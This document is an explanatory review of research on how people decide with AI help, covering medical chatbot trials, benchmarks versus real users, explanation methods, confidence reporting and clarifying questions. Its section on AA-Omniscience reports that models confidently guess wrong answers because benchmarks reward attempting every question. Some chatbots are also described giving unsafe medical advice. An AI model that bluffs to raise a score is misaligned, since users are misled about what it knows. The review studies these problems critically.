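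*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) suggests a reason. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated several chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the models, while the laypeople rated all of them about equally well. Laypeople also found the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete harder to understand. This is weak evidence because there were so few raters, but it is consistent with the Oxford figures. It is also consistent with *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial of 68 students, who had some basis for judging a reply. They chose the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases with a language model and 32.4% without one.

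The scoring somewhat exaggerates how much was lost between the chatbot's answers and what users wrote down. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalized. A user who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69%, although only a third of her list would have been right. The rule also helps a model that answers the full scenario with a long list. Users who wrote down only the condition they found most likely lost points, but had not necessarily understood less.

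The choice of a course of action doesn't have this problem, since everyone had to pick exactly one of five options, and it matters more for a patient's health. The gap is smaller there but still large for the best model, GPT-4o, which on its own was right in 64.7% of cases, at least 20 percentage points more often than the people who used it. Llama 3 on its own was right in 48.8%, and the difference between it and its users could be due to chance. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

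### Two accounts of the same haemorrhage

The researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. They didn't rerun the models on the users' own words, which would have shown exactly how much people left out. In 16 of the 30, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. One user with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of the 16, the user mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In the other nine, or 30% of the sample, the user never added anything. This is close to the 26-point drop between the full scenario and the conversation, though 30 conversations are too few to say that omissions explain all of it.

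In one example from the trial, two people given the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), consulted GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues present this as a case of inconsistent replies to very similar messages, but their notes to the transcripts add that only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding, so some of the loss happened before the chatbot replied. The first reply was still bad, because a terrible headache with a stiff neck is a reason to seek urgent help however it began. A doctor would also have asked about the onset. The patient knew how the headache began and would have said so if asked,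 but she had no way of knowing that this detail mattered more than the rest.

Other conversations went wrong because of the model. In two of the 30, the first reply was correct, but the model added wrong suggestions once the user gave more details. In two others, the reply focused on a single term that had little to do with the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply to someone in Britain recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some users restricted the answers by asking closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress. Llama 3 at first misinterpreted one user's symptoms of renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), but the user steered the conversation to the right conclusion.

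### Exam scores and simulated patients

Developers usually test a model's medical knowledge with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. To see whether a benchmark could have predicted the trial's results, Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users answered the matching scenario correctly. Across the scenarios, the models' benchmark scores were largely unrelated to their users' scores.

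A medical exam question contains a complete case, with the relevant findings already selected and worded by someone with medical training. Exams can reveal gaps in a model's knowledge, but even a model with a perfect score may receive an incomplete description from a user, who may then misread its reply.

Simulated users should in principle do better, because a second language model plays the patient and has to hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues ran 300 such conversations with GPT-4o playing a patient with no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, nearly twice the rate of real people, and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. They also varied far too little, choosing either the right action all ten times or a wrong one all ten times for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

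When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher for the course of action, a slope of 0.2 to 0.3. Perfect prediction would give a slope of 1. For naming conditions, there was no relation. These slopes are imprecise because they rest on ten scenarios per model. They also understate how well the simulation could rank scenarios. If simulated scores ranged from 0% to 100% and people's from 20% to 60%, the slope would be only 0.4 even with every scenario in the right order. But even a simulation that ranks scenarios correctly isn't much use as a safety check if developers can't use it to predict how often people will fail.

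According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), language models simulate people poorly because their messages are predictable, cooperative and well structured. A simulated patient, for example, is unlikely to forget where the pain is. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier findings that tests with simulated users estimate an assistant's real performance poorly and hide differences between demographic groups.

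Using a stronger model to simulate the user doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the real people, and more capable models were not consistently more realistic. Adam Mahdi, one of the Oxford researchers, argues in the university's announcement that chatbots need testing with diverse, real users, much as new medicines need clinical trials.

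### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

The pattern also appears outside medicine. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave people 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and let them chat with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. They also put each question to both models 50 times without a user. For each question, we can therefore compare how well a model did alone with how well people did when using it.

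Part of the difference comes from the format of the benchmark. When the models had to reply with a single letter, as many benchmarks require, their accuracy differed from their users' by 21 percentage points on average. The difference fell to 10 points when the models could answer in their own words. The rest comes from the conversation. Only 34% of conversations went the way a benchmark assumes, with people typing the question nearly word for word, getting an answer and submitting it.

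In more than 300 conversations, the user ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone answered correctly all 50 times. GPT-4o gave the right answer in 36% of these conversations, a wrong one in 21% and no clear answer in 43%, so in nearly two thirds of them it never showed the user a correct answer. In most of these conversations, the user didn't start with the original question, and often asked a related one that left out something essential, such as a number needed for the calculation.

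In the Oxford trial, the larger loss came after the chatbot replied. The tasks probably explain the difference. A user who reads that the answer is C only has to submit C, while someone with a headache who reads a list of possible causes has to decide which one applies to her. Multiple-choice trials are therefore less likely to reveal this loss than trials that ask for a real decision.

Conversation also helped some people reach the right answer on questions that the model alone almost always got wrong, a gain that no benchmark would show. In nearly half of these cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, apparently because of how the user phrased the question. In others, the user noticed the model's mistake and corrected it, which happened more often with the weaker Llama.

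People also did much better with a chatbot than without one. When they answered first on their own and then with the AI, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. This is compatible with the Oxford result because Chang and colleagues compared people who had a chatbot with people who had nothing, while the Oxford control group had the internet.

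For anyone choosing between models, the most important finding may be how much the difference between them shrank when people used them. Alone, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. With users, its lead was 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 points when they first tried the question themselves. The Oxford trial offers weak evidence of a similar pattern. Command R+ was the worst of the three models at naming conditions from the full scenario but had the highest share of conversations in which a relevant condition came up, although that lead could be due to chance.

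Chang and colleagues also tried to improve the simulated user by training it on real conversations. Before training, its results correlated at about 0.4 with people's accuracy on new questions, and it greatly overestimated how well people would do because it didn't make human mistakes. After training, the correlation rose to about 0.64. For Llama, however, asking the model the question in free text gave a correlation of 0.61, so the trained simulator added little there. A developer would also need thousands of real conversations to train the simulator, and might have to collect new ones when the task changes.

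### Old models, invented cases and nothing at stake

The Oxford trial has three obvious weaknesses. It tested models from 2024, and far better ones have since replaced them. The illnesses were invented, and nobody's health depended on the answers.

Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that users would necessarily benefit. Their argument is good for naming conditions, because the models alone were already right in 94.9% of cases and better medical knowledge could add only about five points. The models had much more room to improve on the course of action. Newer models may also lose less information in conversation if they ask better questions or write clearer replies, and the 2024 data can't rule that out.

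Evidence on later models is mixed and mostly doesn't include users' decisions. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases without any users. The best model was 78% accurate at choosing between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. Newer models were not better overall, though the reasoning models had become better at recognising when self-care was enough.

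Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, examined real conversations, which also addresses the complaint about invented cases. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories, up to February 2026, of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which included 15,555 conversations about health. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the safety of the replies and judged about one conversation in five to be high-risk. Among conversations about symptoms or existing conditions, it judged between 33% and 48% to be high-risk. The share of high-risk conversations rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and fell with GPT-5.2 in two of the four countries.

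That trend is weak evidence that the models got worse. Each conversation is rated by its worst message, so longer conversations have more chances to count as high-risk, and people may have brought more personal and difficult problems to newer models. The ratings also come from an AI judge, not a clinician, and the study doesn't record what anyone did after reading a reply. It does show that models newer than those of 2024 still gave unsafe replies to real users.

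Its second set of ratings bears on the information lost on the way from the user to the chatbot. The judge rated the same replies again, this time with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, such as a chronic illness. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe were now rated unsafe for that user. Advice to fast, for example, carries little risk for a healthy adult but a serious one for someone with an eating disorder. These users had already typed the relevant fact, but in a different conversation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat it as something the model could plausibly have known, but that depends on whether ChatGPT had access to the earlier conversations when it replied.

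The Oxford study used invented cases, which could bias its results in either direction. A real patient can feel her symptoms and answer any question about them, while a participant knows only what is in the scenario. But doctors wrote the scenario to include everything relevant, along with some distracting details. A real patient has to notice her symptoms and describe them herself, so she may well leave out more.

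Participants received £2.25, and some surely typed a line or two and moved on. Such low stakes could help explain why people using a chatbot did worse than the model alone. They are a weaker explanation for why those people named relevant conditions less often than the control group, which had just as little at stake. Chang and colleagues paid ten cents for each correct answer, and their users also did worse than GPT-4o alone on most subjects. Someone with chest pain at night has far more at stake than participants in either study, and might question the chatbot more carefully or be too frightened to take in the answer.

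The trial also connected people to the models through the developers' programming interfaces. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) explains that a model's consumer version may have different instructions, tools and safeguards, any of which can change its replies. Results from one version may therefore not apply to the other.

The best check would be to repeat the trial with newer models. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a Huazhong University of Science and Technology study that its registry entry lists as completed, gives each of 6,360 people one of 48 cases. They first guess at a diagnosis and a level of care, then answer again after using either a search engine or DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. The researchers also test models alone on the same cases, so they can measure both how much each person's answers improved and how far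 they fell short of the AI's. The design could favour the chatbot, because the researchers exclude people who finish in under 360 seconds with DeepSeek but only those who finish in under 180 seconds with the search engine, which may leave more careful people in the DeepSeek group.

A smaller trial targets what is lost when users describe their symptoms to a chatbot. Capital Medical University's *Improving the Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* had not begun recruiting when its registry entry was updated in June 2026. It plans to give some of its 525 participants a three-minute method for describing symptoms along six dimensions, modelled on how doctors take a history. Participants will then use ChatGPT, Gemini or sources without AI. If the method raises chatbot users' scores more than the scores of participants without AI, a good part of what chatbot users lose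 must come from how they describe the case.

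## Explanations that point to what the person is missing

A better way of describing symptoms gives the AI better information, but designers have more often tried to inform the person by having the AI explain its answers. Nearly half of the 370 effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis came from teams whose AI gave explanations, and on average the explanations made no clear difference.

### What an explanation can add

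Most explanations describe how a model reached its output. They might colour the words in a hotel review that pushed the model towards "fake", or list how much each feature of a house raised or lowered the predicted price. *Explanations are a Means to an End* proves that such an explanation is worthless to an ideal decision-maker who already sees the case and the prediction. The software calculates the explanation from those two things, so it can't contain anything about the truth that they lack:

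R(case, prediction, explanation) = R(case, prediction)

By the same argument, an ideal decision-maker who sees everything the model sees doesn't need the prediction either.

Real people, by contrast, can look at a whole X-ray and miss the shadow. An explanation can help them use evidence that is already in view, or help them learn when the model fails. So before building an explanation, a designer can check whether people leave much of that evidence unused when they answer without help.

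*Explanations are a Means to an End* applies this check to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Their own answers already reflected almost all the information in the explanations, which changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. In the other, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, which they could hardly do unaided. Heatmaps of the words behind the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 10 points, but heatmaps that coloured words at random raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Much of the benefit probably had little to do with which words the model had used.

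### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested a total of 1,626 people across three tasks, one of which was the LSAT questions discussed earlier. In another, people judged whether beer reviews were positive. The AI alone was right on 84% of these reviews and people alone on 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right on 89%, and those who also saw an explanation were right on 88%. As with the LSAT questions, explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

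Bansal and colleagues also point out that earlier studies in favour of explanations used an AI much more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that made people agree with such an AI more often would have raised their scores, even if it didn't help them recognize good advice.

Newer language models write more fluent explanations, but whether these help seems to depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three steps. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer. Seeing an explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 49%.

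LSAT questions gave the opposite result. The AI was right on six questions out of ten. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while people who also read explanations by ChatGPT-5 scored 72.5%. The group with explanations accepted more of the right answers (89% against 63%) and corrected more of the wrong ones (48% against 28%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad. It is easier to check a verbal argument against the question than to check a verbal description of a visual pattern. But each group had only 20 people, and Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of errors, probably because one was copied by mistake.

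*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and finds settings in which explanations reduce how often people accept wrong answers. People may also need to see how their decisions turn out. When Berger and colleagues re-examined the 2024 data, teams with explanations but no feedback did clearly worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). Teams with both explanations and feedback seemed to do better than that partner (g = 0.3), but the estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and is compatible with no difference. Explanations can still fail to help when people get feedback. The people who judged beer reviews got it after every review and gained nothing from the explanations.

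### Making people think first

If people accept explanations too readily, a designer can add cognitive forcing functions, which are procedures that interrupt quick judgments, such as checklists in aviation or a delay before the AI's suggestion appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several on 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

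With ordinary explanations, people followed the wrong advice 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. With cognitive forcing, these figures were 48% and 27%. People without AI chose correctly for 49% of the same meals, so even with forcing, people did much worse with a wrong suggestion than with none.

Across all meals, forcing made almost no difference (57% correct against 56%). Since accuracy rose when the AI was wrong, it must have fallen when the AI was right, and the averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67%. Forcing apparently made people more sceptical of all advice.

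People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which the designs that best prevent people from following wrong advice are often the most frustrating. A milder approach is to leave out part of the explanation so that people have to complete the reasoning themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that this reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions in two studies, one on finding the shortest path through a network and one on correcting spelling and grammar.

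None of these designs takes account of what the person already thinks. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) predict the answer a person is likely to give and explain how the AI's choice differs from it. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's later unaided decisions more than ordinary explanations did, without making their AI-assisted decisions less accurate.

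### From SHAP to ILIV-SHAP

Guo and colleagues also use people's likely judgments, but to decide which parts of an explanation to highlight. They build on SHAP, a widely used method for dividing a prediction among the features behind it. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and gives each feature of a case a Shapley value, which here measures how far the feature moves the prediction.

Suppose the average house costs $180,000. For one house, a large living area adds $40,000 and good materials add $10,000, and a model that uses both correctly predicts $230,000. SHAP gives the living area a score of $40,000 and the materials $10,000. A buyer who noticed the size but overlooked the materials guesses $220,000. She needs to hear about the materials, but the larger SHAP score draws her attention mainly to the size.

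ILIV-SHAP divides the value of the prediction among the features, instead of the prediction itself. It measures that value with the ILIV, the single-case version of complementary information value. The software first calculates the model's prediction from each subset of the features. In this example, the predictions are $180,000 from neither feature, $220,000 from the living area, $190,000 from the materials and $230,000 from both. It then calculates how well the ideal decision-maker would do on such houses if given each of these numbers along with the person's guess. Finally, it divides the gains among the features in the same way as SHAP.

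The formula can give high scores to features that people already use. If the model is always right, the ideal decision-maker ignores the buyer's guess and reports the model's number. Its errors for the four subsets are then 50, 10, 40 and 0 thousand dollars, and the squared errors are 2,500, 100, 1,600 and 0. Adding the living area, which the buyer already used, reduces the squared error by 2,400 if it comes first and by 1,600 if it comes second, for an average of 2,000. The materials, which the buyer missed, average only 500.

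This happens because the ideal decision-maker sees only one number from the model, not the features behind it. Two features that change the prediction in the same way therefore get the same score, even if the person overlooked only one of them. Her judgment does affect the scores, because it affects how much weight to give the model's number, but the scores can't show which feature she missed.

### The house-price experiment

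Guo and colleagues tested the method in a preregistered experiment, meaning they recorded their plan in advance. They asked 421 people in the United States to estimate the prices of 12 houses each, drawn at random from 733 in Ames, Iowa. Participants first guessed all 12 prices without help. They then went through the houses again, this time seeing the AI's predictions, and could revise their guesses. They earned $3 plus a bonus that shrank as their squared errors grew.

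Participants saw six features of each house. Four were easy to understand: the year of construction, living area, garage size and number of fireplaces. The researchers renamed the other two, the year of remodelling and a rating of the materials and finish, "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales. A participant might read that Feature X was 380 and have no way of knowing what that meant.

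One AI model used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy, and the other used only the four clear ones. Their average errors were nearly equal, at 14.3% and 14.5% of the sale price. But the six-feature model could add more to what people knew. Its complementary information value was 4.6 percentage points of error, compared with 2.0 for the four-feature model.

Participants saw the prediction alone, the prediction with a SHAP table, or the prediction with a SHAP table that used ILIV-SHAP to order the features and highlight the high-scoring ones. A note described the highlighted features as those from which the model got a significant amount of "human-complementary information". The results table shows how far participants' average error fell between the first and second guesses, in percentage points of the sale price.

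| Model | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

SHAP alone was no better than no explanation with either model. Compared with no explanation, highlighting reduced error by about one point more with the six-feature model, the finding Guo and colleagues emphasize, but by about one point less with the four-feature model. Averaged over both models, error fell by 6.14 points with highlighting and 6.15 with no explanation. A designer would therefore need to know how much a model adds to people's judgments before highlighting anything.

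The published p-values understate the uncertainty because the tests treat each person's 12 answers as independent, and someone who prices one house badly will probably price others badly too. Each of the six groups had only 62 to 79 people.

It is also unclear how the highlighting helped. Participants with the six-feature model didn't simply copy it more, since their final guesses were further from its predictions with highlighting than with SHAP alone (an average difference of 30% of the sale price, compared with 21%). A few extreme answers dominate these averages, though. Highlighting always appeared with SHAP values and the note about complementary information, and no group saw features highlighted at random. The random heatmaps for hotel reviews show why such a group would have been useful.

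The disguised features make the experiment an unusual test of an explanation. A participant who saw Feature Y highlighted could only conclude that the AI knew something she didn't, whereas a radiologist whose attention is drawn to a shadow can look at it again and judge it for herself. Guo and colleagues regard the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge that they built the missing information into it.

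Calculating the scores also required collecting unaided guesses from other people beforehand. A hospital would need similar records of its doctors' initial judgments. Even then, the scores would reflect what those doctors tended to miss, which may differ from what a particular specialist misses.

### Does a more complementary model help more?

Guo and colleagues also conclude that the model with the higher complementary value improved people's decisions more. Across all three conditions, error fell by 6.24 points with the six-feature model and 5.96 with the four-feature model, but by their own test this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.555 after correcting for multiple tests).

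The whole advantage comes from the groups that saw highlighting. In the other groups, the four-feature model helped slightly more, with a fall of about 6.3 points compared with 5.9, though this difference could also be chance. Deliberately varying the complementary value is a fairer test than comparing four unrelated tasks, but the result gives little evidence that the measure predicts how much people will improve when they see only a prediction.

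The measure may have failed here because it leaves out much of what participants gained. Without any explanation, their error fell by 6.33 points with the four-feature model, about three times its complementary value of 2.0. Complementary value counts only what a prediction adds after an ideal decision-maker has corrected the scale of people's guesses. Someone who has never bought a house in Iowa may rank the 12 houses sensibly but price them all too high. Any accurate model can correct that, and since the two models were equally accurate, they probably did so about equally well. Complementary value might predict improvement better among experienced estate agents, who already know the general level of prices.

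### Choosing which evidence to show

A reader can learn from a highlighted feature's value and from the fact that the software selected it. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) analyse software that shows only a few features of each case and makes no prediction. A naive reader takes these features at face value and makes her best guess about the rest. A sophisticated reader also learns from what is absent. For example, if the software mentions garages only when they are unusual, she will infer from a missing garage entry that the garage is ordinary.

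They prove that a selection of features designed for sophisticated readers can perform arbitrarily badly with naive ones, and that finding the best such selection can be computationally intractable. They therefore recommend designing for naive readers. In a simulation with about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, choosing up to ten features separately for each home reduced a naive reader's loss by more than half compared with showing the same features for every home.

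The ten chosen features worked better than all 43. An ideal decision-maker could never do worse with more features, so either the selection used something beyond the 43, such as the price itself, or the simulated reader's beliefs contained errors. No people took part, so it is unknown whether real readers behave more like the naive or the sophisticated kind.

In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) choose evidence from written text with a method that avoids the weakness of ILIV-SHAP. Suppose a model estimates the risk of heart trouble from an X-ray, and a doctor also has a radiologist's written report. From past cases, the researchers estimate how likely heart trouble is for each combination of the model's risk score and the findings in the report. A finding that the risk score already reflects barely changes this probability, so it gets little or no credit, however important it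 is medically. The researchers then train a language model to list the findings that add the most to the risk score, and reward it only for findings that are in the report.

This method points out what the AI's recommendation has missed, but it can also start from a person's own first decision and list the evidence she overlooked. The researchers first tested it on risk scores they had built to leave out two known findings, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them, and report that it identified both. They also report that it improved people's decisions in a controlled study, but the task was moderating online content. For the medical version, they interviewed two physicians.

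## Changing how the model behaves: confidence, questions and training

Highlighting a feature changes how people see a model's answer, but not how the model produces it. Developers can also change the model itself by having it report its confidence, having it prompt users for details they left out, or training it on the decisions people make with its help.

### Confidence that never reaches the reader

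When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it calculates a probability for each option, but chat users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information the text conveys. They gave MMLU questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, a Google model, and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. For short trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o mini whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". They chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

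In the first experiment, 122 people read the questions with a model's answer and its usual explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy. With GPT-3.5, their estimates differed from the observed accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average.

A warning could correct some of that overconfidence, but people also had trouble telling which answers were wrong. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, GPT-3.5's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% of the time, while readers' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The figures were 75% and 60% for PaLM 2, and 78% and 59% for GPT-4o mini. Developers could obtain the models' probabilities through the programming interfaces, but the explanations conveyed little of that information.

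In the second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations that differed in length and in whether the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People gave lower estimates when the model expressed doubt and higher estimates when the explanation was longer, but the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers of the long explanations gave the right answer the higher estimate 54% of the time, compared with 57% for people who saw only the answer and a statement of confidence.

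Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence. They reanalyzed the second experiment rather than running a new one, keeping only the readers' estimates for which the wording happened to match. These estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

After estimating the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice question, participants also chose an answer themselves, but matched wording didn't make these choices more accurate. They had very little relevant knowledge of their own. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases, and when they chose a different one they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Learning that an answer is doubtful helps only someone who has a better source. A patient at home could call a doctor or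 check a medical website, so matched wording may help her more than it helped these participants.

### When a less accurate AI helps more

In *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025), people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. They were right 55% of the time unaided, so they had useful knowledge of their own. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could revise their own answer.

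The researchers varied the AI's accuracy and its metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They measured sensitivity as the chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one. A developer can fix poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the model's confidence percentages, but rescaling can't separate right answers from wrong ones that got the same percentage.

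Suppose a person is right on 57% of the animations and her AI is right on 66%, but the AI's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. The best she can do is follow it every time and score 66%. Now suppose a second AI is right on only 55% but reports low confidence exactly when it is wrong. She can follow it on the 55 animations in every hundred that it gets right and use her own judgment on the other 45, where she gets about 26 right, for a total of 81%. The second AI is less accurate but much more useful to her because she can tell when to rely on her own judgment.

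Li and Steyvers tested this on 110 people, each paired with one of five AIs. The last column of the table comes from their formula for an ideal user who has the group's unaided accuracy and is equally likely to be right on every animation.

| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
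| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People with the 55% AI did better than people with three of the four more accurate ones. All five groups also came within four points of the ideal, though the true ideal is somewhat higher because people who know when they are guessing can also use that knowledge. Coming this close is surprising after so many experiments in which people followed advice in the wrong cases. But a number from 0 to 100 next to each answer is a much simpler guide than an explanation, and these participants judged 100 animations and saw the correct answer after each one. Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis lacked such practice and feedback.

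The advantage disappears if the person has nothing to contribute. Someone who can only guess should always follow the AI, so only the AI's accuracy matters. This fits the MMLU result, where better information about the models' reliability did not change people's decisions.

A sensitivity of 0.99 is also far above what current language models achieve. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that most published figures for factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In the dots experiment, people whose AI had a sensitivity of 0.76 reached 69%, only two points above the group whose AI gave useless confidence, though that group had started two points higher. Showing the confidence of today's models should therefore help somewhat, but much less than the most striking rows of the table suggest.

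### How often current models guess

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that benchmarks without a penalty for wrong answers encourage models, and the laboratories that train them, to attempt every question. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score.

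The firm's main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. A model gains one point for a right answer and loses one for a wrong one, so it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* defines it as wrong answers divided by all attempts that were not correct, including refusals. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong.

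In November 2026, Artificial Analysis put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October, it had put the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. Suppose each model knew the answers to 60 of 100 questions. At 59%, a model would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline 16, so 28% of the answers its users saw would be wrong. At 4%, it would give about two wrong answers, or 3% of what users saw.

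The hallucination rate can change a lot between versions from the same developer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut its rate from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, so the later rise to 59% partly reversed that cut. Google's rate changed much more. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led the first ranking in 2025 mainly because it was the most accurate model, but its hallucination rate was 88%.

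A low rate doesn't prove that a model is useful, because a model can achieve one by declining nearly every question. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, has the highest accuracy on the same page, at 67%, and a main score of 43. Those two figures imply that it answered about 24% of questions wrongly and declined only about 9%.

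Declining to answer also withholds correct answers when a model is poor at recognizing its errors. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% would mean withholding more than half of its right answers. For a person who can check, a doubtful answer is better than a refusal if it comes with a percentage that reflects how likely it is to be right. She can ignore answers below 50%, which leaves her no worse off than a refusal would, and check the rest. Someone who tends to believe whatever the model says may be safer with a refusal.

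### Asking for what the user left out

The model's confidence cannot help much if its answer is based on a wrong picture of the case. Some users in the Oxford trial never gave the chatbot a detail it needed, and often the simplest remedy would have been for the chatbot to ask for it.

A question is worth asking if some possible answer would change the decision and the improvement is worth the user's time. Suppose the woman in the umbrella example asks a chatbot about rain without saying where she is going. Given the payoffs in that example, she should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one third. If the chance is 10% on the coast and 60% inland, the chatbot should ask where she is going. If it is 50% on the coast and 70% inland, she should take the umbrella either way, and the question would only delay her.

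Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that models ask too few useful questions because of how they are usually trained. Developers typically reward a model for each reply separately. Judged this way, a general answer to "my stomach hurts" looks more helpful than "where does it hurt?", although the question may lead to a much better answer two messages later. CollabLLM therefore rewards a reply for how the rest of the conversation turns out. For each candidate reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward adds a score for how well the task went to another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write. The penalty discourages the model from asking about everything.

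They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in this way and tested it with simulated users on mathematics, programming and writing. On the mathematics problems, the untrained model reached the right answer 11% of the time. Instructing it to ask clarifying questions raised this to 12.5%, and the most successful training method raised it to 16.5%. The instruction alone also led the model to ask unnecessary questions, which made conversations repetitive.

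Training improved the style of the conversations more than their results. In the writing task, the interactivity score rose from 62 with the instruction to 92 with training, while the finished document's similarity to the intended one rose only from 35.0 to 36.8. A language model gave the interactivity scores, and the training had rewarded a very similar judgment, so the large rise is not surprising. The simulated users are also a weakness, since they tend to be more cooperative than real people.

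But Wu and colleagues also asked 201 people to write documents with either the trained model or an ordinary one. The trained model raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Questions evidently don't have to waste people's time if a model chooses them well. The result is weaker evidence about decisions, because a patient may not notice advice for the wrong illness as easily as a writer notices the wrong kind of draft.

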